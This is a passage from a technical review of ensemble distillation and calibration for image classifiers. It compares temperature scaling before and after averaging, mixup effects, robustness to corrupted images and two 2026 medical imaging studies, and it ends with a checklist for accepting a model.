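Park and colleagues' definition of ECE does not include temperature scaling, and their figures appear to be unscaled. Hydra's 12.7% and the weight-averaged student's 13.4% are close to the 12% to 13% that Nam and colleagues measured for similar students before scaling. In Nam and colleagues' 2022 table, scaling reduced every student's ECE to between 4% and 5%. Scaling would probably also remove most of the differences in ECE between the students in Park and colleagues' table.

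Scaling could also change the ranking by NLL. The Gaussian student's NLL is 0.114 lower than the weight-averaged student's, but in Nam and colleagues' experiment, scaling lowered the weight-averaged student's NLL by 0.156. The Gaussian student would also improve, but probably by less because it is less overconfident, so the order after scaling is uncertain. Hydra's NLL is worse than the proxy Dirichlet student's even though Hydra is ten percentage points more accurate, and scaling would very likely reverse that order.

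The proxy Dirichlet student's accuracy was 67.6%, but Nam and colleagues got 78.8% when they distilled four teachers with the same method, with an ECE of 13.8% before scaling and 4.6% after it. Both experiments had four teachers, so the ensemble's size can't explain the difference in accuracy. Differences in tuning or in the students' size are more likely. Nam and colleagues do note that the method suffers when the ensemble is small, because a few predictions give a poor estimate of the Dirichlet parameters. Ryabinin and colleagues used ten teachers, and Malinin and colleagues used 100.

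The reported sizes are puzzling too. Park and colleagues list about 0.38 million parameters for the Gaussian and weight-averaged students, which both reached almost 80% accuracy. The ResNet-56 in Müller and colleagues' experiments has more than twice as many parameters and reached 72% on the same data. Expecting such high accuracy from such a small student would be unwise until someone repeats the experiment. On TinyImageNet, the students were larger but their accuracies were lower relative to the teachers' 68.7%, at 58.3% for the Gaussian student, 56.8% for Hydra and 46.1% for the weight-averaged student.

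### Which student to train

The natural baseline is a single network trained on the ensemble's average prediction, with a fitted calibration temperature. If the application needs only class probabilities, the weight-averaged student is a reasonable next step, because it takes no longer to run than the baseline. In Nam and colleagues' experiment, it took about twice as long to train as the baseline, or more than three times as long with perturbed images.

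If the application needs the members' disagreement, the Gaussian student has the most encouraging results, although they come from one group. A Dirichlet student is easier to build and makes more sense for an ensemble of tens of networks, where separate heads would require a lot of computation. Hydra suits a small ensemble if each head can have some layers of its own.

Whichever design an engineer picks, it is worth computing the JSD between the student's members on validation images and comparing it with the teachers' JSD on the same images. If the student's JSD is close to zero, as it was for the BatchEnsemble trained from scratch, running several members wastes computation. The cause may be the transfer set rather than the design, which the engineer can check by computing the teachers' JSD on the transfer images at the temperature used in training. If that is also close to zero, a more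 flexible student won't help.

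## Calibrating an ensemble and its student, and testing them on shifted data

An ensemble, or a student with several members, produces several sets of probabilities for each image. Averaging them usually lowers confidence, so temperatures that calibrate each member are often wrong for the average.

### Why averaging lowers confidence

An ensemble can be calibrated even when its members are badly overconfident. Suppose four members classify a picture as A or B. Three give A a probability of 0.99, and the fourth gives A 0.01 and B 0.99. The ensemble's probability for A is (3 × 0.99 + 0.01)/4 = 0.745. If A is the true class of 74.5% of such pictures, the ensemble is perfectly calibrated on them, although its members are 99% confident and right only 62% of the time on average.

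The reverse can also happen. Suppose three members each have a confidence of 0.8 and are right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Members' votes | Share of images | Ensemble confidence | Ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 52% | 0.80 | 98.5% |
| Two against one | 48% | 0.60 | 80.0% |

Every member is perfectly calibrated, but the ensemble's average confidence is 70% and its accuracy is 90%.

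Wu and Gales (2021) show in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that this is a general problem. The ensemble's confidence is the average of the probabilities that the members give to the ensemble's chosen class. Each member gives at least that much probability to its own top class, so the ensemble can't be more confident than its members are on average. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy, so an ensemble that is more accurate than its average member must be underconfident.

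Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, work out the size of the effect for two classes. Their score for overconfidence is equivalent to

D = average of (2c − 1) · (c − correct)

where c is the confidence in a prediction and "correct" is 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. D is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For an ensemble,

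D(ensemble) = members' average D − 2V

where V is the variance of the members' probabilities for class A, averaged over images. In the example with four members, the members' average D and 2V are both 0.36, so the ensemble's D is zero. In the example with three members, the members' D is zero and the ensemble's is −0.08.

With two classes, 2V is also the ensemble's gain in Brier score over its average member. The same disagreement therefore improves the predictions and lowers the confidence, and the two effects can't be separated. The ensemble is calibrated only if its members happen to be overconfident by the right amount.

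### Scaling before or after averaging

An engineer can fit a separate calibration temperature T to each member and then average the results. This seems natural, but it makes the members calibrated, which is exactly the condition under which a useful ensemble is underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging first and then fitting one T to the result. The logarithms of the averaged probabilities p̄ₖ serve as logits, so the corrected probabilities are

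qₖ = p̄ₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ p̄ⱼ^(1/T)

In the three-member example, T = 1/3 raises the ensemble's confidence from 0.80 to 0.985 when all members agree and from 0.60 to 0.77 when they split. Both new values are close to the actual accuracies.

They compared the two orders using ResNets trained on all of CIFAR-100 without mixup:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, unscaled | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 | 0.411 |
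| One network, scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Ensemble, unscaled | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Ensemble, each member scaled first | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Ensemble, scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 | 0.303 |

Scaling the members first gave a worse-calibrated ensemble than not scaling at all. After scaling, the members' ECE was 2.1%, so their average confidence was at most about 73%. The ensemble's average confidence could be no higher than that, by Wu and Gales's inequality, but its accuracy was 78.4%, so it was underconfident.

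Scaling after averaging lowered the NLL by only 0.012, compared with 0.10 for a single network, because averaging had already removed most of the members' overconfidence. The T fitted to the ensemble was below 1 in all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, so such a value for an ensemble is not a sign of a mistake.

A third option is to divide every member's logits by the same T before averaging, and choose the T that gives the lowest NLL for the average. Rahaman and Thiery found this worked about as well as scaling after averaging. The fitted T leaves the individual members slightly overconfident, and averaging removes this overconfidence.

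Scaling after averaging never changes the ensemble's predicted class, but applying a shared T before averaging can. Suppose three members give class A probabilities of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.35, with the rest going to class B. The average is 0.53, so the ensemble predicts A. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.99, 0.22 and 0.22, the average falls to 0.48, and the ensemble predicts B. As T approaches zero, the ensemble becomes a majority vote. Fitting T is also harder when it is applied before averaging, because the loss is no longer guaranteed to be convex in 1/T. Rahaman and Thiery used a grid of 100 temperatures to fit it.

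In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) tested the shared T on four tasks. For four wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, separate temperatures improved each member's calibration but worsened the ensemble's. The shared T improved the ensemble's ECE on three tasks, including CIFAR-10, but could worsen it for a small network that classifies graphs. They prefer joint scaling but say the improvements are often modest.

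Wu and Gales also tried different temperatures for different groups of inputs, because a single temperature can lower confidence even where high confidence is justified. They report that this was effective on CIFAR-100.

The same logic applies to training choices. Fredsgaard and Schmidt trained the members longer by stopping at the ensemble's best validation NLL instead of each member's own. The members' individual NLL generally got worse, but the ensemble's error and NLL improved on every task. Temperature scaling then gave no significant further benefit, probably because the stopping rule had already selected members whose overconfidence roughly offset the effect of averaging.

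Tuning weight decay for the ensemble had a smaller effect. The best strength for the CIFAR-10 ensemble was about three quarters of that for one network. Using it lowered the ensemble's ECE from 0.009 to 0.006 and its NLL from 0.129 to 0.127, with no significant change in error. Training a whole ensemble for each candidate value is hard to justify for such a small gain, whereas joint stopping and scaling add almost no computation.

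A student with several members needs to be calibrated in the same way as the ensemble. Nam and colleagues average the members' predicted probabilities, take the logarithm of the average and fit a single temperature T to it. A student with a single output needs only ordinary temperature scaling.

### Mixup combined with an ensemble

Mixup, which trains on blends of images and labels, tends to make a network less confident. Averaging lowers the confidence again, so two methods that each reduce overconfidence can together produce an ensemble that is far too cautious. Rahaman and Thiery demonstrated this on CIFAR-10 with only 1,000 labelled images:

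| Model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no mixup | 63.7% | 20.7% | 1.509 |
| One network, mixup | 66.5% | 7.0% | 1.03 |
| Thirty networks, mixup | 70.7% | 13.9% | 0.961 |
| Thirty networks, mixup, scaled after averaging | 69.9% | 3.3% | 0.910 |

Averaging 30 mixup networks doubled the ECE but improved accuracy and NLL, so anyone choosing by ECE alone would have rejected the better model. The scaled ensemble is slightly less accurate because 50 of the 1,000 images were used to fit T. A validation set of that size was enough to cut the ECE to about 3%, although the result varied by 1.9 points between validation sets.

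The ECE rises quickly with the number of members. In the same setting, it was 7.3% for one network, 12.4% for four and 13.9% for fifteen. After scaling, it stayed near 3% for ensembles of every size. The effect also occurs with larger training sets and without separately trained networks. On the full CIFAR-100 training set with mixup, repeated runs of a network with dropout left on had an ECE of 4.9% individually and 9.1% when averaged.

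Mixup is still useful in an ensemble if it is followed by scaling. With 1,000 training images, Rahaman and Thiery found that scaled ensembles did clearly better with mixup than without it. This may not hold on full data sets, where there is less memorising for mixup to prevent. Rahaman and Thiery also call CAMixup, a modified form of mixup that Wen et al. proposed in 2021, a promising solution.

### Comparing models after scaling

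Before temperature scaling, one student can look better than another just because its logits are smaller. Ashukha and colleagues therefore recommended in 2020 comparing models at each model's best temperature, and Nam and colleagues do so in their main results.

In their experiments with directed steps, which move the training images to where the teachers disagree, an apparent threefold improvement in calibration disappeared after scaling. On CIFAR-100, the student trained with directed steps had an ECE of 0.023 before scaling, compared with 0.073 for plain distillation. After scaling, the ECE was 0.026 with directed steps and 0.021 with plain distillation, a difference within the variation between runs.

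The gain in NLL partly survives. The table compares plain distillation with directed steps for four combinations of student and data:

| Student and data | Raw NLL, plain → directed | Scaled NLL, plain → directed | Share of gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 0.252 → 0.206 | 0.188 → 0.181 | 15% |
| WideResNet-28x10, CIFAR-100 | 0.803 → 0.680 | 0.744 → 0.674 | 57% |
| WideResNet-28x5, CIFAR-100 | 0.932 → 0.744 | 0.804 → 0.742 | 33% |
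| WideResNet-28x5, TinyImageNet | 1.782 → 1.440 | 1.432 → 1.408 | 7% |

Directed steps give the best result in every row, but temperature scaling would achieve much of the raw gain without changing the training. On TinyImageNet, it would achieve almost all of the gain. Only the CIFAR-100 results show a substantial improvement in what the student has learned.

Scaling also raised the widest CIFAR-100 student's deep ensemble equivalent from 1.0 to 1.6 networks with plain distillation, and lowered it from 4.0 to 3.3 with directed steps.

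Figures published as temperature-scaled need checking. For a still narrower student, WideResNet-28x2, Nam and colleagues report the same figures with and without temperature scaling, including an ECE of 0.136 for plain distillation. Fitting a temperature would almost certainly have lowered that ECE, so the figures labelled as scaled are probably raw.

Raw scores still matter when nobody can fit a temperature, for example because there are no labelled validation images. The student trained with directed steps then has an advantage, since its NLL on CIFAR-100 is almost the same before and after scaling.

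### When the images change

The results so far come from test images that resemble the training images. In use, images may differ because a camera is out of focus or a hospital has bought a new scanner. McAfee and Barnes cite a 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues as evidence that such shifts make a network's predictions worse. A calibrated network stays calibrated under a shift only if its confidence falls as much as its accuracy.

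A calibration temperature can't ensure this, because it applies the same correction to clear and blurred pictures. An ensemble's confidence, however, can also fall when its members disagree. If four members all give A a probability of 0.99 on a clear picture, the average is 0.99. If blurring the picture makes one of them switch to B, the average for A falls to 0.745, even though every member is as confident as before. This works only if the members react differently to the change.

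Nam and colleagues tested their students on corrupted versions of the CIFAR test sets, which apply 15 types of damage, each at five strengths. These are the averages over all of them:

| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 NLL | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student without distillation | 70.4% | 1.723 | 0.204 | 52.4% | 2.953 | 0.255 |
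| Plain distillation | 72.7% | 1.485 | 0.196 | 53.0% | 2.585 | 0.216 |
| With directed steps | 70.5% | 1.406 | 0.178 | 53.9% | 2.109 | 0.104 |
| Teacher ensemble | 73.5% | 1.036 | 0.093 | 53.9% | 2.091 | 0.096 |

On corrupted CIFAR-100, directed steps halved the ECE and brought the student close to its teacher on all three measures. On corrupted CIFAR-10, they improved NLL and ECE but lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 70.5%, which cancelled almost all of the accuracy gain from distillation. The two students were equally accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, so a test on clean images alone would have missed this drop.

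All the scores in the table were computed without temperature scaling. On clean CIFAR-100 images, temperature scaling removed the whole difference in ECE between the two students, and it might remove part of the difference on corrupted images too. A fair test would use the temperature fitted on clean validation images to scale the saved logits for the corrupted ones, which needs no new training. Without that test, the corrupted-image results show only that students trained with directed steps are better calibrated before temperature scaling.

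Rahaman and Thiery ran such a test for ensembles, training on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with mixup and testing on images with added Gaussian noise. The raw ensemble had an ECE of 15.1%, worse than the 6.6% of its individual members, and temperature scaling after averaging reduced it to 1.7%. Accuracy was 64.6%, only about five points lower than on clean images, so the shift was mild. The result shows that a temperature can remain useful under a mild shift, but doesn't establish that it will under a large one.

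Disagreement between members can also be a sign that the inputs have changed, as it was in McAfee and Barnes's El Niño forecasts. The average entropy of the members' predictions became a less reliable sign as the simulated climate warmed. Gillis and Trappenberg nevertheless list diversity and calibration under shift among open research directions.

### Two medical studies from 2026

Asare also combined the six brain-scan networks, which differ in design, into ensembles. On 1,600 test images, the best network was right 95.6% of the time, and the plain average of all six was right 95.4% of the time. Any two networks gave the same answer on at least 95% of the images, and all six were wrong on the same 52. If six networks with 5% error made independent mistakes, they would almost never all be wrong on the same image. Even always picking a correct network when there was one would have given only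 96.75% accuracy.

Different designs therefore did not produce useful diversity on these images. Faulty labels may be part of the reason. The curator of the combined data set had questioned the label quality of one source collection, and accuracy on images from that collection was 78% to 87%. If a label is wrong, every good network will appear to make the same mistake, and combining the networks in an ensemble cannot correct it.

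The calibration results show that two errors can cancel. Before averaging the networks, Asare scaled each one with a temperature below 1, fitted on validation images that were easier than the test images. On the test images, this lowered the ECE of most networks but raised the NLL of all of them, because it made some wrong answers too confident. Averaging then lowered the confidence again, and the plain average had an ECE of 0.019, better than any single network. Scaling first worked here because the temperatures were wrong for the test set, so it is not a reliable method.

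The networks' accuracies differed much more on scans from another published data set, ranging from 77.6% to 95.0% on the 1,675 images that did not duplicate the original collection. The plain average matched the best network, at 95.0%. A weighted average, with weights fitted on the original validation images, reached 78.3% because it gave 71% of its weight to the network that did worst on the new scans. When networks agree closely on validation images, those images provide little information about which network to trust on other data, so equal weights are the safer choice.

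Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, studied a harder task, outlining a tumour in a three-dimensional scan with a convolutional network. They trained three networks of the same design from different random seeds and compared their average with one network on 271 held-out patients. The ensemble lowered the ECE from 0.069 to 0.059 for the whole tumour and by similar amounts for two inner regions. Its outlines were only slightly better than the single network's.

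The single network and the ensemble were both overconfident, unlike the ensembles of Rahaman and Thiery, so averaging had not lowered confidence enough. The predictions had not been calibrated after training. Temperature scaling the single network might have improved ECE as much, without the two extra training runs of about 29 hours each.

The ensemble was more useful when Shet and colleagues degraded the scans artificially. Under the strongest uneven brightness, the single network's ECE rose by about 25%, but its average uncertainty rose by only about 5%. Disagreement between the three members rose by about 23%, and by about 31% under the strongest blur. These last two figures exaggerate the contrast because disagreement was measured as a variance. Its square root, which is on the same scale as a probability, rose by about 11% and 14% respectively. Disagreement was still more sensitive than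 average uncertainty for a whole scan, but it became slightly worse at showing which parts of the outline were wrong.

### A checklist before accepting a model

1. Check the data splits. Search for near-duplicates between the training and test images, and keep all the images of one patient or scene on the same side. Asare found that 36% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training folder. On the 773 images with no duplicate and no shared patient, accuracy was about four points lower.
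2. Reserve one validation set that no member trains on. Fredsgaard and Schmidt usually got the best results with 1% to 5% of the data, which is 500 to 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. This matters even more for a student whose members share weights, since what one member learns from an image can affect the others.
3. Average the members first, then fit one T to the result. Confirm that the validation NLL falls and that the predicted classes stay the same.
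4. Report accuracy, NLL and the calibration measures on the test images both before and after scaling. Compare the student with a single network trained on labels and with a student of just one teacher. Accept it only if its scaled NLL beats both by more than the variation between runs.
5. Measure the JSD between members on the training, test and shifted images, for the teacher and the student. If a BatchEnsemble student shows almost none, check how its member-specific factors started. For networks trained on labels, Fredsgaard and Schmidt measured a JSD of 0.106 when the factors started at random values of 1 or −1, and 0.007 when they started close to 1.
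6. Repeat the measurements on damaged images, one type and strength at a time, with T fixed at its original value. Look at accuracy as well as calibration, because directed steps improved one and harmed the other on corrupted CIFAR-10.
7. Collect a few hundred labelled images from the place where the model will run. If its confidence is too high there, fit a new T on some of them and test it on the rest. If its accuracy is too low, a temperature won't help, and the model needs training data from the new source.
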